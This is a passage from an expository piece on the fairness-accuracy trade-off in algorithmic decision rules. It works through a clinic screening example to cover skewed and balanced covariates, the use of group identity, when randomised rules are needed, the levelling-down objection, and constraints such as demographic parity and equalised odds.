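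With continuous readings, the effects in this condition are densities, or effects per unit of the reading. The condition matches how Liu and Molinari compute the outline of the achievable set, one direction at a time. If the clinic gradually shifts weight from red errors to blue errors, the cells switch in order of their ratios. In case 1, for example, the middle cell switches once w_b exceeds half of w_r.

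Positive weights on the two errors trace out only the Pareto frontier. To reach the rest of the fairness-accuracy frontier, Liang and colleagues add a term for the gap and minimise

γ_r × e_r + γ_b × e_b + γ_f × |e_r − e_b|

where γ_r and γ_b are positive and γ_f is zero or positive. Their Proposition 1 shows that the minimisers, taken over all such weights, make up exactly the fairness-accuracy frontier. While blue people have the higher error, the formula is the same as one with a weight of γ_r − γ_f on the red error and γ_b + γ_f on the blue error. If γ_f is larger than γ_r, the weight on the red error is negative, and the designer gains from extra mistakes about red people as long as they narrow the gap cheaply enough. Such designers choose points on the rising stretch.

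### Which data produce skew

Skew often arises because the covariates are more informative about one group than the other. Liang and colleagues model this with a numerical type that equals the same function of the covariates for everyone, plus random noise that varies more among blue people. The designer predicts the type, and the loss is the squared error. The same prediction rule is best for both groups, but it is less accurate for blue people, so the covariates are skewed towards red.

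*The Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy in Algorithm Design*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research for general readers, gives the plausible example of an algorithm that uses the number of past visits to a doctor to decide who needs treatment. Few visits suggest that a wealthy patient has been healthy, but a poor patient may have stayed away because of the cost. The number of visits is therefore a worse guide to poor patients' health, and the algorithm is likely to make more mistakes about them. Case 1 of the screening test is similar, since the need rates for blue people (0.3, 0.7 and 0.8) are on the whole closer to one half than those for red people (0.1, 0.4 and 0.9).

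Balance tends to arise when the covariates are equally informative about both groups but relate to type differently in each. Suppose the noise is equally variable in both groups but the function linking covariates to type differs. The two functions are equally accurate for their own groups, and applying either one to the other group adds mistakes. Each group therefore has the lower error at its own optimal point. Case 2 fits this only roughly, because the test is more informative about blue people. But the groups need opposite decisions in the middle cell, and the effect there is large enough to reverse which group has the lower error.

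If the two groups have the same distribution of covariates and types, every cell has the same effect on both groups. All achievable pairs of errors then lie on the line where the two errors are equal, and the frontier is a single point, which designers would choose whatever weight they put on fairness.

A less obvious source of skew is a covariate that means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a person's group does not help to predict their need once the clinic knows their test result. The same decision is then best for both groups in every cell, so the two group-optimal points coincide. Liang and colleagues show that the covariates must be skewed unless this shared point is on the line of equal errors. When they are skewed in this way, both errors rise along the whole frontier beyond that point. Liang and colleagues cite a finding by Ludwig and Mullainathan that seems to fit this condition.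 In data on arrests, race did not help to predict a person's risk once the researchers knew about the arrest.

The conflict in such a case can be severe. Give both groups the need rates that red people have in the screening test, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, but change how many people get each result:

| Test result | Share of red people | Share of blue people | Need rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45% | 30% | 0.1 |
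| Middle | 10% | 40% | 0.4 |
| High | 45% | 30% | 0.9 |

Rule 001 is best for both groups, with errors of 0.13 for red people and 0.22 for blue people. Blue people fare worse only because a larger share of them have a middle result, which says little about what they need. Each cell's ratio is now the blue share divided by the red share, which is 2/3 for the low and high cells and 4 for the middle cell. To equalise the errors, the clinic has to enrol three quarters of the people with low results, which raises the error to 0.40 for both groups. The test isn't biased in the sense of misstating anyone's need, but without knowing people's groups, the clinic can close the gap only by making many more mistakes about both groups.

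Whether covariates are skewed or balanced depends on the loss function as well as the data. Case 2 is balanced if all mistakes count equally. If a missed case counts five times as much as an unnecessary place, enrolling people with a middle result becomes better for red people as well as blue people, so the same decision is best for both groups in every cell. Rule 011 is then best for both, with average losses of 0.36 for red people and 0.26 for blue people, and the covariates are skewed towards blue. The classification can also change with the set of rules that the designer may use. Both kinds of covariates seem to occur in practice, since Liang and colleagues find skew in one medical dataset and approximate balance in another.

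### When the rule may use group identity

If a clinic may treat the groups separately, the lower left corner of the achievable rectangle gives each group its lowest possible error, so that corner is the whole Pareto frontier. By Proposition 3 of Liang and colleagues, the fairness-accuracy frontier runs from that corner along one side of the rectangle to the line of equal errors, or to the end of the side if it does not reach that line. The worse-off group has its lowest possible error everywhere on the fairness-accuracy frontier, so the only trade-off is between the gap in the groups' errors and the better-off group's error.

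In case 1 the corner is (0.16, 0.26) and the frontier runs horizontally to (0.26, 0.26). The clinic can reach (0.26, 0.26) by enrolling blue people with middle and high results, which is best for them, and making deliberately bad decisions about red people. For example, it might enrol all red people with a high result and 31.25% of those with a low result, and turn away the rest. This is a clear case of levelling down, because it makes 100 more mistakes than necessary per 1,000 red people and helps no blue person.

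In case 2 the corner is (0.16, 0.10), so blue people now have the lower error. From there the frontier runs vertically to (0.16, 0.16). Covariates that were balanced become skewed once the rule may use the group. Before, the clinic could lower one group's error only by raising the other's. Now it can give both groups their best decisions, which shows that the test is more accurate for blue people.

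Using group identity makes equality cheaper in all three examples:

| | Equal errors when the rule ignores group | Equal errors when the rule uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Case 2 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Same need rates, different shares of results | 0.40 | 0.22 |

In the last row, group identity has no predictive value, so the lowest possible errors stay at 0.13 and 0.22. But knowing a person's group lets the clinic raise the red error without also raising the blue error.

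Liang and colleagues prove that leaving out group identity makes every designer who accepts FA dominance worse off if and only if the covariates are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error than the other at its own optimal point. Case 2 meets this condition, and every point on the old frontier is FA-dominated by some point on the new one. For example, (0.20, 0.10) is dominated by (0.16, 0.10), which has a lower red error and a smaller gap.

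In case 1, the blue-optimal point (0.20, 0.26) lies on both frontiers, because the blue error cannot go below 0.26 and a lower red error would widen the gap. A designer who prefers that point gains nothing from using the group. Every other point on the old frontier is worse than some point on the new one.

The law often restricts the use of group membership. In the United States, for example, lenders may not base decisions explicitly on race or gender. As Liu and Molinari explain, US law distinguishes disparate treatment (deliberately treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (harming one group disproportionately, whatever the intention). Designers often leave out race and gender to avoid disparate treatment, but a rule that ignores the group can still have a disparate impact. In all three examples above, a clinic that treats the groups alike has to make more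 mistakes to equalise the errors.

Leaving the group out of the covariates may also have less effect than it seems to. If only a few red people have a given set of covariates, that cell barely affects the red error, and its arrow is almost vertical. With many such cells, and others with hardly any blue people, the achievable set comes close to the rectangle. A bank with detailed shopping data could therefore achieve almost the same errors as one that uses gender openly.

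### Other measures of fairness

Liang and colleagues show that Theorem 1 also holds if the designer measures unfairness by the ratio of the two errors instead of the gap between them. Where equal errors are achievable, as they always are with 0-1 loss, the frontier is the same under both measures, because the ratio is one at the same points where the gap is zero.

A larger change is to judge fairness by something other than errors. An employer may count hiring an unsuitable person as an error but judge fairness by whether groups are hired at equal rates. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, allow one loss function for accuracy and another for fairness. Each rule then has two group errors and a difference between the groups' average fairness losses, so the achievable set is a convex solid in three dimensions. FA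 dominance compares rules on the two errors and the size of that difference. Liu and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition, testable on data, for the fairness-accuracy frontier to coincide with the Pareto frontier.

If the clinic in case 1 measures fairness by statistical parity, a rule is perfectly fair when it enrols the same share of each group. Both groups have the same distribution of test results, so every rule that uses only the result satisfies parity. The stretch from (0.20, 0.26) to (0.32, 0.32) is then no longer on the frontier, because enrolling people with low results raises both errors without making the rule fairer.

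If the clinic may use group identity, parity becomes a real constraint. The most accurate rule enrols 40% of red people and 60% of blue people. To narrow this gap with the smallest increase in error, the clinic should change its decisions only in the middle cell. If it enrols red people there with probability s and blue people with probability t, the errors are 0.16 + 0.04s and 0.34 − 0.08t, and the enrolment rates differ by 0.2 × |t − s|. Every choice with s no greater than t is on the frontier, which is now a surface instead of a line. When s and t are equal, the clinic treats the groups alike, and its errors lie on the line from (0.16, 0.34) to (0.20, 0.26), which is the Pareto frontier for a clinic that ignores group identity.

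## Choosing a point and deciding whether it needs randomisation

The frontier rules out the bad choices, but the clinic still has to pick a point on it. In case 1 it can choose anything from (0.16, 0.34) through (0.20, 0.26) to (0.32, 0.32), and in case 2 anything from (0.16, 0.26) to (0.20, 0.10). Liang and colleagues describe five criteria for making such a choice. If the two groups are equally large, they lead to these pairs of errors, with the red error first:

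| Criterion | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | (0.20, 0.26) | (0.20, 0.10) |
| Lowest error for the worse-off group | (0.20, 0.26) | (0.18, 0.18), by lottery |
| Smallest gap | (0.32, 0.32), by lottery | (0.18, 0.18), by lottery |
| Lowest total error with a gap of at most 0.02 | (0.28, 0.30), by lottery | (0.184, 0.164), by lottery |
| Pareto frontier first, then smallest gap | (0.20, 0.26) | (0.18, 0.18), by lottery |

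The lottery is always among people with a low result in case 1 and among people with a middle result in case 2.

### Weighted sums

A designer who wants the fewest mistakes overall weights each group's error by that group's share of the population, and never needs to randomise. The weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line between two error pairs, so one end is at least as good as any point in between. Every achievable pair is an average of the polygon's corners, so a corner, which needs no randomisation, is always among the best choices.

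The weights on the two groups' errors determine which corner is best. In case 2, moving from rule 001 to rule 011 raises the red error by 0.04 and lowers the blue error by 0.16. If the groups are weighted by size, the clinic should make the move unless red people outnumber blue people by more than four to one. If 90% of patients are red, it should stay at 001 and accept an error of 0.26 for blue people, although 011 would reduce it to 0.10. Liang and colleagues note that this criterion automatically gives less weight to a minority. At exactly four to one, every point on the edge between the two rules is equally good, so a lottery between them has no effect on the weighted error.

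The same logic covers most work on choosing who should receive a treatment. Fang, Ridder and Xie (2026), in *Improving on a Lottery*, observe that expected welfare is linear in the assignment rule, so the best rule is typically deterministic if the planner may choose any rule. They study planners who start from an existing lottery, such as those for US work visas or places at oversubscribed schools, and who pay a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With binary decisions and a free choice of rule, the best rule has

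log-odds of enrolment = log-odds under the old lottery + (expected benefit of enrolling) / λ

Suppose the clinic in case 2 currently gives everyone a 50% chance of a place. Of the people with a middle result, 65% need one, so the benefit of enrolling such a person rather than turning them away is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. With λ = 0.3, the log-odds of enrolment are 0.30/0.3 = 1 and the probability is 73%. With λ = 0.1, the probability is 95%. This clinic would randomise in every cell, but only because departing from the old lottery is penalised; randomising does not reduce its errors.

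### The worse-off group

The second criterion, which Liang and colleagues call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the larger of the two errors. Computer scientists call it group distributionally robust optimisation. In case 2, the best deterministic rule is 011, whose larger error is 0.20. Tossing a coin for people with a middle result lowers that to 0.18. In case 1, blue people have the larger error everywhere on the Pareto frontier, and it cannot go below 0.26. Rule 011 already achieves this, so randomising cannot improve on it.

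This is Wald's game against Nature with groups in place of hypotheses. The clinic picks a rule, Nature picks the group, and the clinic's loss is that group's error. If Nature picks red with probability 0.8 in case 2, rule 001 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.18, and rule 011 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. Every other rule has a higher expected loss. Nature can therefore hold the clinic's expected loss to at least 0.18, and the clinic can use the coin to keep it from going higher. Without the coin, the clinic can only guarantee a loss of at most 0.20.

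The two guarantees are equal by the minimax theorem. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) states the theorem for finitely many distributions and notes that it fails without randomised procedures. Here, the guarantees differ by 0.02 without randomisation. With infinitely many distributions, the theorem can fail even with randomisation.

The worst-group criterion therefore requires a lottery when the two errors become equal partway along an edge of the Pareto frontier. This can happen only with balanced covariates. It also depends on the rule being blind to group, which means that red and blue people with the same result must get the same chance. The lottery only partly makes up for this restriction. In case 2, a clinic that used a separate rule for each group would have a worst error of 0.16 without a lottery.

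### Equal errors, and caps on the gap

Equal errors need a lottery in both cases. In case 2, the low and high cells affect both groups equally, so decisions there don't change the gap. Turning away everyone with a middle result leaves the blue error 0.10 above the red error, and enrolling them all leaves it 0.10 below. All eight deterministic rules therefore have a gap of exactly 0.10.

In case 1 the deterministic rules have different gaps. The smallest is 0.02, which two rules achieve: 101, with errors of (0.48, 0.50), and 010, with errors of (0.52, 0.50). An egalitarian designer who may not randomise would choose 101, which enrols people with low and high results and turns away those in the middle. This rule makes about 490 mistakes per 1,000 people, hardly better than tossing a coin for everybody. With a lottery for people with low results, the same designer can close the gap completely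 and make 320 mistakes per 1,000.

A cap on the gap is a milder requirement and the most common one in research on algorithmic fairness. The designer minimises total error among rules whose gap is at most c. In case 1, rule 011 has a gap of 0.06, so a cap of 0.06 or more has no effect. With a smaller cap, the clinic must enrol people with a low result with probability (0.06 − c) / 0.16. For c = 0.02, this probability is one quarter and the errors are (0.28, 0.30). Rule 101 also meets this cap, but its error is 0.20 higher for each group.

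In case 2, no deterministic rule meets any cap below 0.10, but a lottery that enrols 60% of people with a middle result reduces the gap to 0.02.

### Pareto first, then fairness

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose first discarding every policy that another one Pareto-dominates, then picking the least unfair of those left. They approximate the Pareto frontier by solving the weighted-sum problem for a grid of weights, then maximise fairness subject to the resulting linear constraints. They apply the method to targeting awards to students.

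When fairness means a small gap between the same two errors, this criterion selects the same point as the worst-group criterion. Moving along the Pareto frontier towards the blue-optimal point lowers the blue error and raises the red one. The gap and the larger error both shrink while the blue error is higher, then grow once the red error is higher. Both criteria therefore select rule 011 in case 1 and the coin in case 2. They can select different points when the designer measures fairness by something else, such as the share of each group that gets a place.

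*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), which trades off fairness in decisions against fairness in outcomes, points out that a weighted sum cannot find undominated policies where the frontier is not convex. Suppose a clinic has only three rules, with errors of (0.10, 0.30), (0.22, 0.22) and (0.30, 0.10). None of them dominates another. But the middle rule has a weighted average error of 0.22 whatever the weights, and one of the other two always has 0.20 or less, so no weighted sum selects it. The weighted Tchebycheff method avoids this problem by minimising the larger of the two weighted terms instead of their sum. With equal weights, it picks the middle rule.

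If the designer may not randomise, weighted sums of the group errors can still miss the middle rule. But a clinic that may toss a coin between the first and third rules gets expected group errors of (0.20, 0.20), which dominate those of the middle rule. Randomising fills in the dent in the frontier, so weighted sums can then find every undominated point.

### A fixed price for the gap

Many designers would rather penalise the gap between the two groups' errors than set a limit on it. They minimise a weighted sum of the two errors and the gap, with weights γ_r, γ_b and γ_f. At least one best choice is always either a corner of the achievable set or a point with equal errors. This is because the line of equal errors cuts the achievable polygon into two smaller polygons, and the sign of the gap is fixed within each. The objective is therefore linear on each smaller polygon and has a minimum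 at one of its corners. These corners are the original corners plus the points where the line of equal errors crosses the outline. The designer never needs to randomise at an original corner but usually does at a point with equal errors.

In case 1, each point cut from the gap costs two points of red error and one of blue, so the designer gains from equality only if

γ_f > 2γ_r + γ_b

When the two errors have equal weights, the designer removes the whole gap if its weight is more than three times that of either error, and accepts the whole gap if its weight is less than that.

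Equalising the errors adds much less total error per unit of gap removed in case 2 than in case 1. Starting from (0.20, 0.10), it lowers the red error by 0.02 and raises the blue error by 0.08, which removes a gap of 0.10. If each error has a weight of 1, the designer prefers the coin when γ_f exceeds 0.6. The Rawlsian criterion corresponds to setting all three weights to 1, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Its γ_f of 1 is therefore above the threshold in case 2 and well below it in case 1, as the table shows.

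A designer who puts a fixed weight on each point of the gap stops partway along the rising stretch only when that weight is exactly at the threshold. Designers who want to stop there put more weight on each point as the gap grows. For example, someone in case 1 who minimises e_r + e_b + 50 × gap² would enrol 18.75% of people with low results and accept errors of (0.26, 0.29), because closing the last few points of the gap would increase e_r + e_b by more than it reduced the gap penalty.

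The choices of all designers with fixed weights still make up the whole frontier, as in Proposition 1 of Liang and colleagues. Along the rising stretch of case 1, the quantity 2e_b − e_r is constant and at its minimum. Setting γ_f = 1.5 and γ_r = γ_b = 0.5 turns the formula into this quantity wherever blue people have the higher error, so all points on the stretch are tied as the best choice for that designer. A point inside an edge is the only best choice just for designers with other kinds of preferences, such as a cap.

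Liang and colleagues describe the result as in the spirit of Wald and Wolfowitz's 1951 complete class theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem says that every statistical procedure that no other dominates minimises the average loss for some set of prior probabilities. Here the weights on the two groups correspond to the prior probabilities. Only the gap term has no counterpart, because it can make the net weight on one group's error negative, and a prior probability cannot be negative.

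### In how many cells

The clinic's choice is a linear programme, meaning that its objective and requirements are linear in the unknowns, so we can count the cells that need a lottery.

If the test has n possible results, the unknowns are n probabilities, each between 0 and 1 and together subject to m further linear requirements. A linear objective has a best point at a corner of the region these limits allow. At a corner, at least n independent limits hold exactly. At most m of these are the further requirements, so at least n − m of the probabilities are 0 or 1. The clinic therefore has an optimal rule that randomises for at most m results, however many the test has. If only one of the requirements binds, the rule needs to randomise for at most one result.

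A cap on the gap counts as one requirement. Formally it is two, one for each direction of the gap, but both can bind only when the cap is zero, and then they are the same equation. For the worst-group criterion with k groups, the designer minimises a number t subject to each group's error being at most t. This adds one unknown and k requirements, so randomising in k − 1 cells is enough, which is one cell for two groups. Equal acceptance rates and equal error rates among people of the same type are also linear requirements.

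The most familiar requirement is a limited number of places. Rule 011 enrols 60% of people, so suppose that the clinic in case 1 has places for only 50%. For groups of equal size, enrolling people with a high result lowers the average error by 0.70 per place, compared with 0.10 for those with a middle result, so the clinic should enrol the high cell first. That cell contains 40% of the population, which leaves room for half of the middle cell, chosen by lottery, and the errors are (0.18, 0.30). Without a lottery the clinic would have to use rule 001, which leaves a fifth of the places empty and has errors of (0.16, 0.34). The limit on places therefore means that even the worst-group criterion requires a lottery, which it did not in case 1.

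When two requirements bind, the best rule may have to randomise within two cells. If the same clinic must also equalise the two groups' errors, the best rule enrols everyone with a middle result, 7 in 12 of those with a high result and 1 in 6 of those with a low result. Both groups then have an error of 0.387, compared with 0.32 when places are unlimited. Some people with high results are now turned away while some with low results are enrolled, and the linear programme allows this unless the clinic adds a requirement that rules it out.

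Liang and colleagues show that their main theorem still holds under a capacity limit, because the error pairs that satisfy the limit form a convex set. But when the rule may use group identity, the frontier may no longer be a horizontal line. A place given to one group is unavailable to the other, so changing one group's error can force a change in the other's.

### When fine covariates remove the need

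The clinic needs all these lotteries because the test has only three results. With a continuous reading it could do without them, because of a theorem of Lyapunov. Suppose a finite number of quantities are spread over the readings so that no single reading holds a positive amount of any of them. Each set of readings then has a list of how much of each quantity it contains. By the theorem, the collection of these lists, over all sets of readings, is closed and convex.

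The middle range contains four categories of people, since red and blue people may or may not need a place. The empty set of readings contains nobody from any category and the whole middle range contains everyone, so by convexity some set of readings in the range contains exactly half of each category. If the clinic enrols the people in that set and turns away the rest of the middle range, it makes as many mistakes of each kind in each colour group as a fair coin would on average.

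Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, explain that the elimination theorem of Dvoretzky and colleagues rests on this result. They also extend the theorem to a problem in which an opponent chooses the distribution of the data from a possibly infinite set. A deterministic rule is still enough if the data contain variation that the opponent's choice does not affect. In one of their examples, the data are a point in a square and the opponent influences only the horizontal coordinate, so the vertical coordinate can serve as a random number generator.

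Suppose that the middle result in case 2 covers readings from 0 to 1, spread evenly in both groups. The need rate rises steadily with the reading, from 0.3 to 0.5 among red people and from 0.8 to 1.0 among blue people, so the averages are still 0.4 and 0.9. Enrolling people with readings between 0.25 and 0.75 includes half of the people of each group and type, and it gives both groups an error of 0.18, like the coin. A doctor would find that rule hard to defend, because it turns away people with readings above 0.75, who are more likely to be in need than those in the same group it enrols. It is better to enrol everyone with a reading above 0.5, which gives both groups an error of 0.17, just as switching only the upper half of the middle result did.

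Liu and colleagues go further and give conditions under which lotteries are never on the frontier at all. Their margin condition concerns near-ties. Let Δ(X) stand for the effects of enrolling people with covariates X on the two errors and on the difference in the fairness measure, and let q be any set of weights on these three effects, scaled to length one. The condition requires a constant C and an exponent m, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that for every q and every δ > 0

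P( |q · Δ(X)| ≤ δ ) ≤ C × δ^m

Whatever weights the designer uses, the share of people for whom the decision is almost a toss-up must shrink to zero as δ, the margin that defines "almost", shrinks to zero. The three-result test violates this condition. In case 1, a designer who gives blue errors half the weight of red errors is exactly indifferent about the middle cell, which holds 20% of people, so the share stays at 20% or more however small δ is.

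Under the margin condition and a mild condition on the size of the losses, the achievable set is strictly convex (Liu and colleagues, Theorem 2.1), so its outline has no straight edges. Each set of weights then has only one best rule, and that rule is deterministic. It follows that any rule that randomises for a positive share of people lies strictly inside the outline, which Liu and Molinari had already proved for the version with two errors. The margin condition can fail even with continuous data. For example, it fails if both groups have the same distribution of readings and the designer measures fairness by acceptance rates, because the third effect is then zero for everybody.

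Most tests have more than three possible results but not a continuum of them. Randomising in one cell is enough to reach any point on the frontier, so the change in error from avoiding the lottery depends on how many people are in that cell. With 100 equally common results, rounding the split cell to "enrol" or "do not enrol", whichever is nearer, changes each group's error by at most 0.005.

These results also assume that the clinic may enrol any set of readings. If it has to use a cut-off, it can need to randomise again, however fine the data. For example, suppose the need rate over the middle range falls from 0.5 to 0.3 among red people but still rises from 0.8 to 1.0 among blue people. The best single cut-off that equalises the errors gives both groups an error of 0.186. Tossing a coin between the cut-offs at the two ends of the middle range lowers this to 0.180. A rule that could enrol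 only the lower part of the middle range would lower it further, to 0.174, but that rule isn't a cut-off.

### The levelling-down objection

On the rising stretch in case 1, the clinic makes both groups worse off to make them equal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that designers should reject it. They trace it to a habit of measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. By that measure, a system that works equally badly for everyone is as fair as one that works equally well. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because designers end up with the view without having argued for it.

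They give several grounds for rejecting levelling down. Where accuracy has value in itself, as in medicine, levelling down harms people needlessly. It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and may stigmatise the group it is supposed to help. It wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the purpose of equality law. It is also unjust under most theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require only that everyone have enough. They object to harm that does not help bring about a gain for the disadvantaged group.

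The move from (0.20, 0.26) to (0.32, 0.32) fits that description if 0-1 loss is the right measure of harm. Out of every 1,000 people in each group, the clinic makes 120 more mistakes about red people and 60 more about blue people. But 15 red people and 45 blue people get care they need and would otherwise have missed. If a missed case counts five times as much as an unnecessary enrolment, enrolling blue people with a low result lowers their average loss, and the move is an ordinary trade-off between the groups.

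Levelling down happens only when the designer minimises the gap between group errors, caps it tightly or penalises it heavily enough. If the rule ignores group identity, the covariates must also be skewed. Weighted sums and the Pareto-first criterion never select a dominated pair of errors, nor does the worst-group criterion if the designer breaks ties in favour of lower errors. In case 2, the coin isn't levelling down because it lowers red people's error from 0.20 to 0.18, although it raises blue people's from 0.10 to 0.18.

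One reply is that some people accept equality on these terms. Liang and colleagues include designers with this preference in their framework because experiments have found people who hold it. They report that in one experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, 31% of subjects chose more equal allocations of money although another option would have left nobody worse off. They add that this is a minority preference and take no position on whether anyone should hold it.

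The experiments support the reply less than the figure suggests. *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005), an earlier working paper, describes one of them in detail. Each of 58 subjects at Berkeley made 50 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The possible divisions formed a step shape with two efficient corners, one better for the subject and one better for the stranger, so anyone who wanted a more equal division than the corners offered had to waste tokens. The analysis left out five subjects who often wasted tokens on both sides, and a few stray choices by the others.

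Of the remaining 2,636 choices, 762, or 29%, were wasteful. Of these, 513 cost only the stranger, and 424 of the 513 made the division less equal. In 215 of them the subject took the maximum and left the stranger nothing. Another 213 choices cost only the subject, and all of them reduced inequality. They came from 10 of the 53 subjects. These subjects gave up their own money to be equal, whereas a clinic that makes worse decisions imposes the loss on its patients. When subjects imposed the loss on someone else, they mostly did so to get further ahead.

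The subjects could also have randomised by tossing a coin between the two efficient corners. This would have made the expected payoffs more equal without wasting anything, just as a lottery between two rules makes group errors more equal. Fisman and colleagues raise this possibility and find that their data do not support it.

Instead of requiring equal rates, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group and raising those that fall below it. Meeting such a standard for group errors can still require randomisation. If the clinic in case 2 limits each group's error to at most 0.19, no deterministic rule meets the limit, but enrolling a random 43.75% to 75% of people with a middle result does. If the clinic in case 1 sets the limit at 0.25, no rule, randomised or not, can meet it with the present test, because the blue error cannot go below 0.26.

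The clinic would then need better data, which can also change the trade-off between the groups' errors. Liang and colleagues point out that new covariates could turn skewed covariates into balanced ones. Suppose that a second question splits the people with low results in case 1 into two equal halves. Among blue people, nobody in the first half needs a place and 60% of the second half do. Among red people, 10% of each half need one. The clinic should enrol everyone with a middle or high result, as before, plus 30% of the second half. Both groups then have an error of 0.248. That is lower than the lowest error blue people could get before, and no rule can lower either group's error without raising the other's.

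## Constraints on decision rates that call for randomisation

Group error adds up two kinds of mistake. Two groups can therefore have the same error even if the clinic misses many people in need in one group and enrols many people without need in the other. Much of the research on algorithmic fairness compares more specific rates instead:

- The acceptance rate is the share of a group that gets decision 1.
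- The false positive rate is the share that gets decision 1 among members of type 0, who do not need it.
- The false negative rate is the share that gets decision 0 among members of type 1, who do.

Each rate can be constrained to be equal in both groups. Requiring equal acceptance rates is called statistical parity or demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two further constraints in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalised odds requires both the false positive and the false negative rates to be equal, and equal opportunity requires only equal false negative rates.

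In case 1 of the screening test, rule 011, which enrols everyone with a middle or high result, has these rates:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 520, or 31% | 140 of 420, or 33% |
| False negative rate | 40 of 480, or 8% | 120 of 580, or 21% |

The acceptance rates are equal, but the clinic misses a blue person in need more than twice as often as a red one.

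The choice between these constraints matters even for a perfect test. A clinic that knew exactly who needed the programme would enrol 48% of red people and 58% of blue people. This would violate equal acceptance even though the clinic made no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues criticise equal acceptance for this, and designed equalised odds to be a constraint that a perfect predictor always satisfies.

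Equalised odds imposes two linear requirements on the probabilities a(x), and each of the other constraints imposes one. Unless stated otherwise, the rule may use a person's group, as in most research on these constraints.

### Equal acceptance rates

When the covariates are coarse, few deterministic rules accept exactly the same share of both groups. Agarwal and Deshpande give an example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*. Scaled up to 800 people, it has 400 each in groups A and D. Everyone in group A has the covariate value x1, and 300 of them are of type 1. In group D, 200 people have the value x1, 100 of them of type 1, and the other 200 have the value x2, all of type 0.

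A deterministic rule accepts all of group A or none of it, but it can accept none, half or all of group D. The acceptance rates are therefore equal only if the rule accepts everybody or nobody. Accepting everybody misclassifies 100 people in group A and 300 in group D, while accepting nobody misclassifies 300 in group A and 100 in group D, so either rule is wrong about half of the people.

A randomised rule can accept half of group A by lottery and, in group D, everyone with x1 and nobody with x2. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate. On average, the rule makes 200 errors in group A and 100 in group D, so the expected error rate is 300/800, or 3/8. Without the constraint, the lowest possible error rate is 1/4.

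A cell's score is the share of its people who are type 1. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best rule always ranks each group's cells from the highest score to the lowest and accepts the top share r of each group. If the boundary falls inside a cell, a lottery picks the right number of people from it, so the rule randomises in at most one cell per group. Any other rule with acceptance rate r replaces some of these people with others who have lower scores, which adds mistakes.

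The remaining step is to choose r. Accepting more people from a cell with score S adds a mistake for each person of type 0 and removes one for each person of type 1, so the error changes at the rate 1 − 2S. As r grows, the rule reaches cells with lower scores, so this slope never falls. The error is therefore a convex, piecewise linear function of r. In the example, the people added have an average score of 5/8 up to r = 1/2 and 3/8 beyond it, so the slope is −1/4 and then +1/4.

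Because the pieces are linear, the designer only has to check the values of r at which one group reaches the end of a cell. At these values, only the other group may need randomisation, so with two groups, randomising in one cell is enough.

The screening test with the same need rates in both groups (0.1, 0.4 and 0.9) but different distributions of results shows how much randomisation can reduce error. High results cover 45% of red people and 30% of blue people, and the only deterministic rules that equalise acceptance enrol nobody or everybody. With groups of equal size, those rules have errors of 0.475 and 0.525 respectively. The best randomised rule has r = 0.45 and enrols everyone with a high result and 37.5% of blue people with a middle result, for an error of 0.19. Without the constraint, the lowest possible error is 0.175.

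Accepting both groups at the same rate does not guarantee that the rule picks suitable people from each. Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm deliberately accepts unqualified members of one group and later cites their failures to justify discriminating against that group. Accepting the top-scoring share of each group prevents this, but only if the scores are accurate for both.

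### Equal false positive or false negative rates

The same approach works for equal false positive rates, except that the accepted shares can now differ between the groups. Agarwal and Deshpande fix a false positive rate, accept each group's top scorers until it reaches that rate, and then search for the best rate. The error is again convex, because each false positive in a cell with score S comes with S / (1 − S) correct acceptances, and this ratio falls as the rule moves down to cells with lower scores.

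Requiring equal false negative rates can call for randomisation in the same way. In case 1, a clinic that may use group identity does best to enrol red people with high results and blue people with middle or high results. It then misses 120 of the 480 red people in need (25%) and 120 of the 580 blue people in need (21%). To close this gap, the clinic can either enrol some red people with a middle result, which adds about 10 mistakes per 1,000 red people, or turn away some blue people with a middle result, which adds about 14 per 1,000 blue people. If the groups are equally large, it should enrol 26% of red people with a middle result, chosen by lottery.

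The average error rises only from 0.210 to 0.215. Without a lottery, the clinic could equalise the rates exactly only by enrolling nobody or everybody, which would give an average error of 0.53 or 0.47. But if it accepted a difference of up to five percentage points, its original rule would already comply, so much of the lottery's apparent value comes from insisting on exact equality.

### Fine scores and penalties

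According to several well-known results, the best rule under these constraints is deterministic. These results avoid randomisation either by assuming fine-grained scores or by not requiring exact equality.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study the decision to detain or release defendants before trial. They seek the rule that prevents the most violent crime, net of a fixed cost for each person detained. They assume that risk scores have a positive density from 0 to 1, so no single score covers a positive share of people. If detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule is then to detain everyone at or above a cut-off that depends on the person's group. For example, it might detain white defendants with a risk of at least 10% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 20%.

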